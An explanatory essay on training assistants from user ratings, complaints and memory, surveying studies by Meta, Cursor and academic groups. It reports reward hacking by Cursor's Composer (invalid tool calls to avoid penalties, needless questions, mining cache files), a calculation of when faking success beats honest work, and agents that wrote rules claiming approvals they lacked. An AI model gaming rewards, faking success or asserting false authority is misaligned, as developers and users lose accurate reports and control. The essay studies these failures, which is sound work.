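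The reward model also scored proper refusals too low. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a correct one, and an answer without a heart counted as a 0. Han and colleagues tried filtering harmful examples out of the training data with a safety classifier, but this barely helped, probably because removing the hearts users gave for unsafe answers leaves the correct refusals in the data, still without hearts. They kept the data and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. It mostly did, though safety violations were still more than a percentage point higher in both heart-trained versions.

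### A simplified example of the weights

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether their business plan is sound. A frank answer that points out a flaw scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for predicted hearts. A flattering answer scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.9 for predicted hearts. Both are equally safe, so safety doesn't affect the choice. Helpfulness has a weight of 0.7, as in Meta's experiment.

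| Heart weight | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.49 | Frank |
| 0.1 | 0.56 + 0.02 = 0.58 | 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62 | 0.49 + 0.27 = 0.76 | Flattering |

This is a simplification, because Meta used a separate set of prompts for each reward and didn't add up all three scores for a single answer. But it shows how the weights determine how much helpfulness can be lost for a given gain in hearts. The two answers tie when the heart weight equals the helpfulness weight times the helpfulness lost, divided by the hearts gained. If the flattering answer lost only 0.01 in helpfulness, it would win at any heart weight above 0.01.

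For this reason, a low weight doesn't prevent reward hacking that barely reduces helpfulness, such as adding a friendly goodbye. At a weight of 0.1, the share of the model's messages containing "bye" nearly tripled, and the model answered a greeting with a farewell. Han and colleagues nevertheless saw no obvious reward hacking in this version and thought it struck a healthy balance.

For future work, they suggest a different rule that rewards predicted hearts only when an answer is already helpful enough. In the example, a minimum helpfulness of 0.75 would rule out the flattering answer no matter how many hearts it might get. The company would still have to choose the minimum, and the rule would depend on how accurately the helpfulness model scores answers.

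### A smaller role for ratings

Nie and colleagues gave user ratings much less influence when training Meta's character chatbots. Trained annotators supplied the main reward, and predicted thumbs up only helped to pick examples for the assistant to imitate. For each of many recent user prompts, a model wrote several answers, the reward models scored them, and the best answer went into the training set if its score was high enough. If the thumbs model gives flattering answers higher scores, it can influence which answer gets picked, but the assistant can't spend thousands of training steps searching for the answers that model scores highest.

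A model can still be trained too hard on a reward when the reward is based on annotators' judgements. The twelfth version of the chatbot beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons according to the reward model trained on user traffic, but in only 43.7% according to the one trained on internal conversations. In the A/B test, use among active users fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply. Nie and colleagues concluded that a very high score from a reward model is a warning sign, and they now aim for a win rate of about 60% and no more than 65%.

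Their reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on annotators' choices up to mid-November 2024 correctly predicted only 54.6% of the next batch of choices in live chats, little better than guessing. After they added that batch to the training data, a new model correctly predicted 66.9% of it. A reward model trained once on hearts would probably go out of date too, as the assistant changes and users come to want different things from it.

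### Users or annotators?

Han and colleagues argue for user ratings because annotators follow guidelines written by researchers. Training on annotators' judgements therefore optimises for what researchers think users want, while an assistant is supposed to serve the users themselves. They treat a heart from a user as a practical substitute for a direct measure of satisfaction.

The main objection is that a rating records how someone felt at one moment, usually before they had used the answer. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, asked people to rate answers from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and again about two days later, when a related email suggested that they might have acted on the advice. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned that it had been repealed. Trust fell for 32 of the 71 answers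 rated twice and rose for 8.

The study had only eight participants, and more than two-thirds of the conversations it captured were about homework. The change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but the researchers tested five qualities, and the change would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The study is better evidence that people revise their ratings than of how often they do.

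Larger studies support a more specific version of the objection, that people reward answers that please them at their own expense. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down. They used a classifier to find conversations in which Claude might have distorted the user's beliefs, made a moral judgement for them or taken over a personal decision. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs up than average.

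The share of positive ratings was well below average where there were signs that users had acted on such advice, often with regret, for example after sending a message Claude had written for them. But it was above average where users had apparently come to believe something false, since people can't mark an answer down for an error they haven't noticed. The figures are limited because each thumb applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

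Asking for a rating after the outcome is known should at least help with regret. *RLHS* (2025) compared models trained on immediate feedback with models trained on feedback given after a simulation of what happened next. The models trained on immediate feedback produced higher satisfaction at the time, but the others did better on ratings given in hindsight and on how well the advice served the user. Outside a simulation, though, a company would have to wait days or weeks to learn how most advice turned out.

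This doesn't show that annotators are a better source. They also judge answers on the spot, and they don't live with the results. Their advantage is that a company can tell them to check facts and mark flattery down. Even so, Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers gave little protection against an assistant taking over the user's judgement. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt it into doing this, and used the reward model to pick the best. Picking from more answers barely changed how often the behaviour appeared. The reward model didn't favour the behaviour, as users' thumbs ratings did, but it didn't correct it either, so a company that wants its assistant to leave decisions to the user has to reward that separately.

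## Training on what users say and do next

The user's next message often gives the reason that a thumbs down leaves out. To measure how much the reason helps, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model insert errors into good answers, then had two models revise the answers. Compared with no feedback, Gemini 3 Flash repaired about 3 percentage points more of the errors when told only that the answer was wrong, and about 9 points more when the feedback explained the fix. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the gains were about 10 and 32 points.

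Correcting an answer helps only the user who complained. To help later users, the company has to turn the complaint into training data. Methods for doing this differ mainly in how much of the user's message they use.

### Rewriting the rejected answer

Jin and colleagues train the model to prefer an answer rewritten after a user complains over the original answer. When the developer types "Don't touch the public interface", the rewritten answer fixes the test and leaves the interface alone. Training makes the model more likely to give that answer to the original request, without a complaint.

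They took conversations from real WildChat users but kept only the users' messages, and had Llama 3.1 8B write new replies in place of ChatGPT's. This avoided training on ChatGPT's text, but a user's complaint about ChatGPT's answer may not fit Llama's. They also scored each pair with a reward model and dropped any rewrite that scored below the original, along with examples of low overall quality.

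OpenAI's o3 then compared the Llama model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones in held-out conversations. The model won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% afterwards. Ten people also judged 50 answers each, and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

Most of the improvement didn't depend on the content of the users' complaints. In a control experiment, the model answered the same requests again without seeing the complaints, and training on those answers brought the win rate to 46.3%. The content of the complaints therefore accounts for about 6 of the 20 points gained. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of instruction-following, the scores were nearly the same, at 35.2% with the complaints and 34.7% without.

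Removing the filters had a far larger effect, cutting the gains from 23.4 to 2.5 points on the users' own conversations and from 17.7 to 3.3 on standard tests. A company that uses this method relies on its reward model to identify which complaints are worth using, so it will lose any good correction that the reward model scores low.

Drawing training data from many users also helps. Conversations from 1,268 users worked better than the same amount of data from 10 users.

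Jin and colleagues had to simulate the users for mathematics. They took 10,000 wrong solutions in which human annotators had marked the faulty steps, and generated comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on solutions rewritten in response to these comments raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. This shows that accurate complaints are useful, but a real student who asks for help often can't find the faulty step.

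### Learning in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewrite and the reward model. They show the model the original request together with the user's next message, and calculate how likely it would now be to write the answer it gave. They do this for each token, which is a word or part of a word:

advantage of a token = log(its probability with the user's next message) − log(its probability without it)

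Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the answer. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show how the calculation works.

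| Token | Probability without the objection | Probability with it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Nearly all the penalty falls on the comma, because the answer should have ended there. Once the comma is there, the rest of the sentence is about as likely with the objection as without it. Probabilities must add up to 1, so making the comma less likely makes other continuations more likely, including stopping after "YES". A thumbs down would have penalized the whole answer, including the correct first word.

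The method is a form of self-distillation. Distillation trains one model to imitate another, and here the model learns to imitate how it would have behaved if it had already seen the user's next message. The advantage, averaged over the model's own answers, is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its behaviour without the message and its behaviour with it, so raising the average makes the two more similar.

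Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations, which earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback. These users were real, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the data was off-policy. The results for Qwen3-8B were modest:

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
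| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, rising from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on maths and coding. The IFEval result is the clearest evidence that the model follows instructions better, because a program checks the answers. But the 1.1-point gain on IFEval amounts to only about six of the test's roughly 540 prompts.

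Many messages in a conversation aren't feedback, and the method handles these well. When a user asked for an email and then typed "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout, so training would hardly have changed the model. The method is worse at distinguishing a correction from a change of mind. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, informal words in the first draft, such as "Hey" and "Quick", got large negative advantages. This is appropriate if the user had wanted a formal email all along, but if the user only wanted to compare two styles, training would make emails more formal for everyone.

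The method can also adapt a model to one person, but Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this only on simulated users. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B simulated a user who preferred short, casual summaries, and it also judged the results. The trained model beat the untrained one more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. When the simulated user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted. This is an easy case because the simulated user is consistent and always objects to summaries it doesn't like, and the judge applies the same preferences.

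### A score and a written hint

Some reactions, such as "Thanks, that worked", are good evidence about the answer but don't show how to improve it. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes two signals from each reaction. It trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, while people are using the assistant.

After each answer, a judge model reads the user's reply, or the tool's output if the assistant used a tool. It scores the answer +1 for good, −1 for bad or 0 for unclear. If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge also writes a hint of one to three sentences. For the developer's complaint, the score would be −1 and the hint might be "Fix the test without changing any public function."

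The score raises or lowers the probability of the whole answer. The hint works token by token, much like the user's message in hindsight self-distillation, except that the model receives the judge's summary instead of the user's own words. Training adds the two losses with equal weight, or uses one if the other is missing.

Bad hints can make this training unstable, so the judge writes three and the system picks the one that changes the set of the model's most likely tokens the least. The system also caps a hint's effect on any single token. In a separate experiment on tool use, answers kept getting longer without the cap until half hit the length limit, compared with a fifth with it.

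A more basic problem is that the judge is instructed to treat every request for a change as negative feedback, so a user who likes a draft and asks for a shorter version to send by text message would lower the draft's score.

Qwen3-32B simulated all the users in the personal-assistant experiments, playing a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher who used OpenClaw for school maths homework. The student wanted answers that didn't look as if an AI had written them, the teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted friendly comments. Wang, Chen and colleagues counted how many sessions it took before the assistant's first reply met the user's preference three times in a row.

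| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Score and hint | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Score only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (memory) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (memory) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the signals clearly worked better than using either alone. But when each user had a separate model, the combined method was no faster than the memory systems Mem0 and Cognee. Training used eight GPUs, so memory looks like the better choice for one person's preferences, unless the text it adds to every prompt becomes a problem.

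The preferences were also unusually easy to satisfy. Grading counted as detailed if it was at least 100 tokens long, and comments counted as friendly if they contained phrases such as "well done!" In one example, the comment was "Correct answer: 189 hours" before training and several paragraphs of praise with emojis afterwards. This teacher may have wanted that, but the experiment can't show whether the model learned to be encouraging or just to praise excessively.

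### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor has trained on the reactions of real users at a much larger scale. It first used the technique for Tab, its code-completion feature, and in March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described how the company had extended it to Composer. Each cycle had five steps:

1. The editor recorded how users reacted to the current version of Composer.
2. Cursor's systems turned billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
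3. Training adjusted all the model's weights.
4. Automated tests, including the company's own CursorBench, checked that the new version hadn't become noticeably worse.
5. If the results were good, Cursor released the new version and began again.

The whole cycle took about five hours, which was possible because most tasks were short and users usually reacted within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. The rewards were noisy, so each update needed a large batch of data to make progress. Training on reactions to older versions of the model would have made progress harder and made the model more likely to develop a habit past the point where it helped.

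Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test among people using Auto, the setting where Cursor chooses the model. Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell 10.3%.

These are small improvements. If 10 in 100 sessions had contained a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% would leave about 9.7. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error, so an outsider can't tell how certain the gains are. The first two measures are close to what Composer was trained to improve, so they show that training worked as intended. A measure that played no part in the reward, such as how many bugs users later found in the code, would be better evidence that the code had improved. The fall in latency is useful in itself and may have made users a little more patient with everything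 else.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer also found ways to avoid penalties without doing better work. One was to send invalid tool calls (the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs) on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so these attempts could never receive a negative reward.

Suppose that a success earns +1 and a failure earns −1, and that Composer can solve a type of difficult task 30% of the time. An honest attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Training could therefore make broken calls more likely without rewarding them, because it made honest attempts at such tasks less likely and never penalised broken calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, so an honest attempt would be the better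 choice. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem.

The other hack was harder to spot because it looked like good behaviour. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking another question worse than doing the work. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through its monitoring and altered the reward function until the share stabilised.

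The assistants that Meta trained on users' heart reactions, which learned to say goodbye too early, had the opposite problem of asking too few questions. Neither reward measured whether a question was needed.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users, since every step between the user's reaction and the final reward may contain a flaw to exploit. But they argue that it is also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and will object, which alerts developers to the flaw.

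Cursor's own examples give this limited support. Cursor found the needless questions through monitoring rather than user complaints. The questions probably annoyed some users, but not in a way that lowered the reward enough to stop the behaviour. Users can correct a hack only if they notice it and react in a way that affects the reward.

The same scoring shows how much depends on noticing. Let *q* be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, and *p* the chance that the user notices a faked success. Then

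average reward for an honest attempt = 2*q* − 1

average reward for a faked success = 1 − 2*p*

The agent does better by faking whenever *p* is less than 1 − *q*. If it can solve 90% of tasks of some kind, it does better by faking only if users catch fewer than 10% of the fakes. If it can solve 30%, it does better by faking if users catch fewer than 70%. Users therefore protect least against faking on difficult tasks, which also tend to be the hardest for them to check.

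For example, an agent that can't find a bug might add code that hides the error message. The test passes, the developer accepts the edit, and it stays in the codebase because nobody has a reason to look at it again. This would count as a success under both of Cursor's signals. Jackson and colleagues' argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, but the reward can capture only what users notice, usually within the hour.

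Simulations are also better protected against hacks than the argument suggests. In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* described hacks in artificial tasks where the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a project. In one, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Cursor found both with monitoring agents. A company that trains on live users can use similar agents to inspect a sample of the sessions in which nobody complained.

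Cursor's later publications put more weight on other methods. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2 and also trained with hints, much as OpenClaw-RL does. If the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, for instance, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and trained the model to act more as it would have with the reminder. Cursor wrote these hints itself instead of taking them from users' replies, and the Composer 2.5 announcement gives no new results from live users. By November 2026, Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok but not Composer among its models. The five-hour cycle is therefore best treated as Cursor's practice in early 2026.

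Jackson and colleagues expected longer tasks to change the method. If an agent works alone for hours, its user reacts less often, but each reaction should be more informative because the user is judging a finished piece of work. Longer tasks would also make a five-hour cycle harder to sustain.

### Does the content of a complaint help?

Researchers disagree about whether the text of a complaint improves training or it's enough to know which answers went wrong. To test this, Liu and colleagues took requests that had led to complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice, once from scratch and once after seeing the original answer and the complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate one set of answers or the other. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by researchers, and on WildBench, which has longer and more complex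 requests from real users.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The complaints helped in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess what users want but haven't said may follow clear instructions less closely. The from-scratch answers were also hard to beat, because GPT-4o-mini was stronger than most of the models that users had complained about and would have avoided many of their mistakes without the complaints.

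Training only on whether feedback was positive or negative didn't work reliably either. Liu and colleagues used KTO to favour answers that users had praised over those they had complained about. Training on LMSYS conversations lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 but raised Mistral's MT-Bench score from 3.09 to 3.88.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback is useful and that the evaluations are at fault. They took 1,000 real complaints that a model had classified as relevant to other users. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B each revised the original answers with and without seeing the complaint, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each revision resolved the user's issue. Seeing the complaint raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B.

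Yet when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions directly, it usually preferred the one written without the complaint. It often did so even when its own earlier check had found that only the other revision fixed the problem. In 215 such cases with revisions by Gemini 3 Flash, it chose the corrected answer 34.0% of the time and the uncorrected one 62.8% of the time, with the rest ties. With revisions by Qwen3-8B, it chose the corrected answer in 54.0% of 274 such cases.

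One of two explanations Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer is that a model struggles to recognise a correction it couldn't have made itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's repairs of planted errors, it chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time if it could fix the error unaided, and 72.2% if it had needed feedback.

The other explanation is that models revising without feedback tend to polish the style, and judges favor polished answers. A further result supports this. When two answers differed only by a planted error, the judge picked the one without the error at least 96% of the time. It could evidently detect most errors, but gave them too little weight when the answers also differed in style.

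### How far to trust the new evidence

The results on real conversations are less reliable than they look, because human annotators agreed well with the automatic check on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24, from 63 cases). The check determines which issues count as resolved, so the rise from 70% to 89% depends on it. The finding about judges also depends on it, because the same check selected the cases in which the corrected answer should have won. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the check.

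The comparison is also biased towards the revisions written with the complaint, because the check measures whether a revision does what the user asked for, and only one of the two revisers had seen the complaint. If a user wrongly insists that a correct date is wrong, a revision that changes the date would count as "resolved" but make the answer worse. The planted errors avoid this problem because the feedback on them was accurate, but that also means they provide no evidence of how often real users are right.

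Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers without training any model. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but Liu and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt. A model that revises an answer well in response to a complaint can still learn the wrong general lesson when trained on thousands of complaints.

Even so, the bias towards polish is a serious concern, because most of the evidence for these training methods comes from AI judges. This bias could hide real improvements or reward a model for a smoother style that users never asked for. The filter in Jin and colleagues' method might discard good corrections for the same reason.

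A company can test this directly by showing some of the users who complained both revisions, unlabeled and in random order, and asking which one solves their problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' annotators found such comparisons too difficult, partly because the answers were long and covered unfamiliar subjects, but users who complained at least know what their complaint was about. For code, the company can also run tests that the model hasn't seen, which would catch some mistakes that users would miss.

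## Adapting through memory without retraining

A user's complaint can have a lasting effect without training if the company's software stores it, or a note based on it, in memory. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) reports that Claude Duet, a personal assistant announced in October 2026, uses the memories, skills and app connections people have already set up in Claude. It checks their email and calendars during the day and drafts replies without waiting for a prompt.

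### How a correction becomes a rule

Suppose the owner of a small design firm asks an agent to deal with a late delivery. The agent emails the client a new date, and the owner writes, "Do not email clients before asking me."

An agent can follow a user's instruction for the rest of a conversation because the message is still in its context. The software has to store the instruction for the agent to follow it in a later conversation. Mem0, one of the memory systems compared with OpenClaw-RL, uses a language model to pick out short statements from a conversation and save them. Other agents edit their own files. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which the agent logs what it has learned from feedback, then promotes some of those lessons into the files that guide its later work. The users in its tests give feedback but don't edit the files.

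The wording of the stored note can change what the agent does. Here are four notes that a model might write about the owner's message:

| Stored note | What the agent may do when another client needs an update |
|---|---|
| "Ask before emailing clients." | Draft the email and wait for the owner |
| "The owner disliked the email about the late delivery." | Send the email, because this one isn't about a delivery |
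| "Ask before contacting anyone." | Wait for the owner, and also ask before replying to a colleague |
| "The owner approves emails to clients." | Send the email, because the note looks like permission |

The note also has to reach the model at the right time. Some agents load a controller file, often called AGENTS.md, into every conversation. With a larger memory store, the software usually searches for entries that seem relevant to the current request. A request to "sort out the unpaid invoice" doesn't mention email, so the search could miss the owner's rule. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to check a paper's statistics and retrieved an earlier task about the same paper. That task concerned the paper's data-processing code and was little help with the arithmetic. A prohibition is therefore safer in a file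 that the agent always loads.

The agent could also write a skill file for client updates, with steps to draft the message, show it to the owner, wait for approval and send it. This is clearer than a one-line note, but it only works if the agent opens the file. Making the email tool block messages to clients until the owner approves them is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets a note.

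### How a rule spreads too far

Das and colleagues tested what happens when agents turn ordinary feedback into lasting rules. Their agents worked for a fictional user whose emails, calendar, finances and health records filled 89 files. Each agent could rewrite its controller files, memory or skills as it did tasks and received feedback. The researchers then switched off updates and gave more tasks to these agents and to copies that had never been updated.

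One agent wrote the rule "Approval needed → Assume standard delegation thresholds, note authority source." When it later had to draft an email telling a vendor's coordinator that a record was still pending, it produced a document stating that the internal approvals were complete and that it had authority for five-day extensions. The design firm's agent could make a similar mistake if it recorded that approval was routine after the owner approved three emails in a row.

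The updates raised the share of test tasks the agents completed from 35.7% to 47.2%. But across all the versions of the safety tests that the researchers tried, the updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), while the unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). The paper also reports a larger gap, with 316 failures in 720 tests after the updates and none before, but those tests were chosen because the unchanged agent had passed them.

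Even the 32% and 24% don't measure everyday risk, because an automated search kept rewriting the tasks to find ones that only the updated agent would fail. Some tests also prompted the failure directly. In one, the user asked the agent to include insurance numbers and banking details in a dinner message to a friend, and the agent included them.

In the selected tests, agents that had changed their skills failed 56% of the time, compared with 39% for those that had changed their controller files and 37% for those that had changed their memory. Skills can contain code, which makes their faults harder to spot than bad wording in a note. For example, one agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when told to.

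Agents can also become less safe without writing a bad rule. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents do only harmless tasks and store what they learned about completing them. When the agents were then given harmful tasks, all seven models tested carried out more of them than before. On BrowserART, a set of harmful web tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 22%. With the stored experience replaced by extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% and 17%, so longer prompts can't explain the increase.

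Zhao and colleagues attribute the agents' unsafe behavior to the records in memory, which mostly cover how to finish a task and seldom when to stop. Storing refusals as well made the agents safer, but they then refused some harmless requests.

Memory can produce reward hacking without training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes agents that exploit simple shortcuts because their records link those shortcuts to past success. If the owner of the design firm tends to praise fast work, the agent's records could favour the occasions when it didn't stop to ask.

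### Choosing between memory and weights

A stored note can change the assistant's next answer to one user, whereas a change to the weights reaches everyone but has to wait for training and a release. The two also differ in how easily people can undo or inspect a change, and in what happens when the company replaces the model:

| | Memory or skill file | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing a change | Edit or delete the text, along with any notes or skills based on it | Restore an earlier checkpoint, which also removes later improvements |
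| Inspection | People can read the text but can't be sure how the model will apply it | People can only test the behaviour |
| Replacing the model | The text carries over, but the new model may use it differently | The change is lost unless the company trains the new model on the same feedback |

The rule about emailing clients belongs in memory, because other users may be happy for their agents to send such emails. Many messages are harder to place because they combine a correction with a personal preference. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* proposes splitting each message into separate points. A point should change the model's default behaviour if an answer must include it to fully satisfy the original request. A point that the answer could omit is a refinement that suits only some situations. Points that are unclear, conflict with the request or ask for something new shouldn't change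 anything.

When Qwen3-8B sorted feedback from real conversations this way, it classified 19% of the points as corrections to the default, 43% as refinements and 38% as nothing to learn from. These labels come from a small model, but they suggest that most of what users write after an answer shouldn't change the model for everyone.

The method stores both corrections and refinements in weights, using two small add-ons to the same model. One changes the default answer, and the other checks that answer and decides whether a refinement would help. With a different model, Ministral3-14B, this scored 53.2 on MemoryBench, a test of learning from simulated feedback. When the refinements were trained into the default answer too, the score was 51.1, no better than the 51.4 from ignoring them.

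All four external memory systems in the paper averaged below the unadapted model on MemoryBench. With Qwen3-8B, they scored 43.0 to 47.5, compared with 49.2 for the model alone. The benchmark measures whether feedback on some tasks improves performance on others, so it is weak evidence about how well memory systems track one person's wishes.

Tan and colleagues compared memory with training when the user rates each task only once. Gemma4-E4B, a small model, worked through 1,800 research tasks and, separately, 2,000 office tasks. A larger model played the user and gave a score and a comment after each task. The table shows how each method changed the average score during the tasks, in points out of 100.

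| Method | What it changes | Research tasks | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSkill | Skill files | −1.1 | −6.5 |
| CASCADE | Memory of successful cases | +2.5 | +0.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | Weights, using the rated attempt | +5.6 | −0.4 |
| Self-Rewarded Exploration | Weights, using extra attempts | +10.7 | +4.5 |

In Self-Rewarded Exploration, the researchers' own method, the agent tries a task seven more times in copies of the original workspace after the user has rated it. The untrained version of the model turns the user's feedback into a marking scheme and scores the new attempts, and those scores are used for training. This produces more training data from each rating, but the research tasks took 24 hours on eight high-end GPUs.

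Training with REINFORCE++ beat CASCADE's memory on research tasks but not on office tasks, so the results don't show that training is generally better. Small models may also be poor at using written guidance. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-9B opened its skill files at most 0.5% of the time and scored about 57 with them and 56 without. GLM-5.2, a stronger model, opened them 35% or 80% of the time, depending on which model had written them, and its score rose from 81 to about 87.

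This matters when a company replaces the model behind an assistant. The owner's rule about client emails would still be in the file, but it could stop working if the new model opened the file less often or interpreted the rule differently.

### Memory and sycophancy

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of the withdrawn ChatGPT update, OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

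Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) have since measured the effect with real users' histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without this history. They counted how often the models failed to point out any wrongdoing by the person asking. Adding a memory profile of the student increased this by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

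Part of the increase in agreeableness may come from having any earlier conversation in the context. Synthetic conversations unrelated to the students made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable and Gemini 9% more agreeable. Gemini's increase was much larger with a memory profile, at 45%.

How the software writes its notes can also affect whether a model adopts a user's mistaken belief. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user defended such a belief. They then counted how often a model switched to the user's wrong answer on related questions that it answered correctly without any context. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it saw the whole conversation and 41.2% when it saw only Mem0's notes. On science and medical questions, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%.

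The notes tended to record the user's belief and leave out the assistant's objections. If a user argues that it's fine to read a partner's private messages and the assistant disagrees, the software may store only "User thinks reading a partner's messages is fine", which gives a later model no sign that the opinion was disputed. When Bensal and colleagues replaced the notes with prose summaries that covered both sides, the rate on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, even though the summaries were about as compressed as ordinary memories. With Mem0's usual notes, the rate fell to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake during the conversation.

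Every conversation was written to contain a misconception, so the 41% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. The researchers, who work at the AI company Writer, tested commercial memory services, not the memory built into ChatGPT or Claude. Their results are more useful as a guide to design. A system that stores a disputed belief should also record that it was disputed.

Memory may affect an assistant's tone more than its verdict. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), personalisation led seven of nine models to use more validating language about moral disputes, but it didn't systematically change whom they blamed. Measuring both tone and verdicts would therefore help a company detect the change in tone without overestimating the harm.

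*OP-Bench* (2026) adds a form of sycophancy specific to memory, in which the assistant agrees that it remembers something it has no record of. The design firm's agent, for example, might accept the claim "I already said you could email this client" without checking.

### What users and testers can see

A page that lists stored memories would let the owner find the note "The owner approves emails to clients" and correct it. To judge the note properly, the owner would also need to see which message it came from, when the agent uses it, and which skill files the agent has based on it. Otherwise, the owner could delete the note but leave the same mistake in a skill file.

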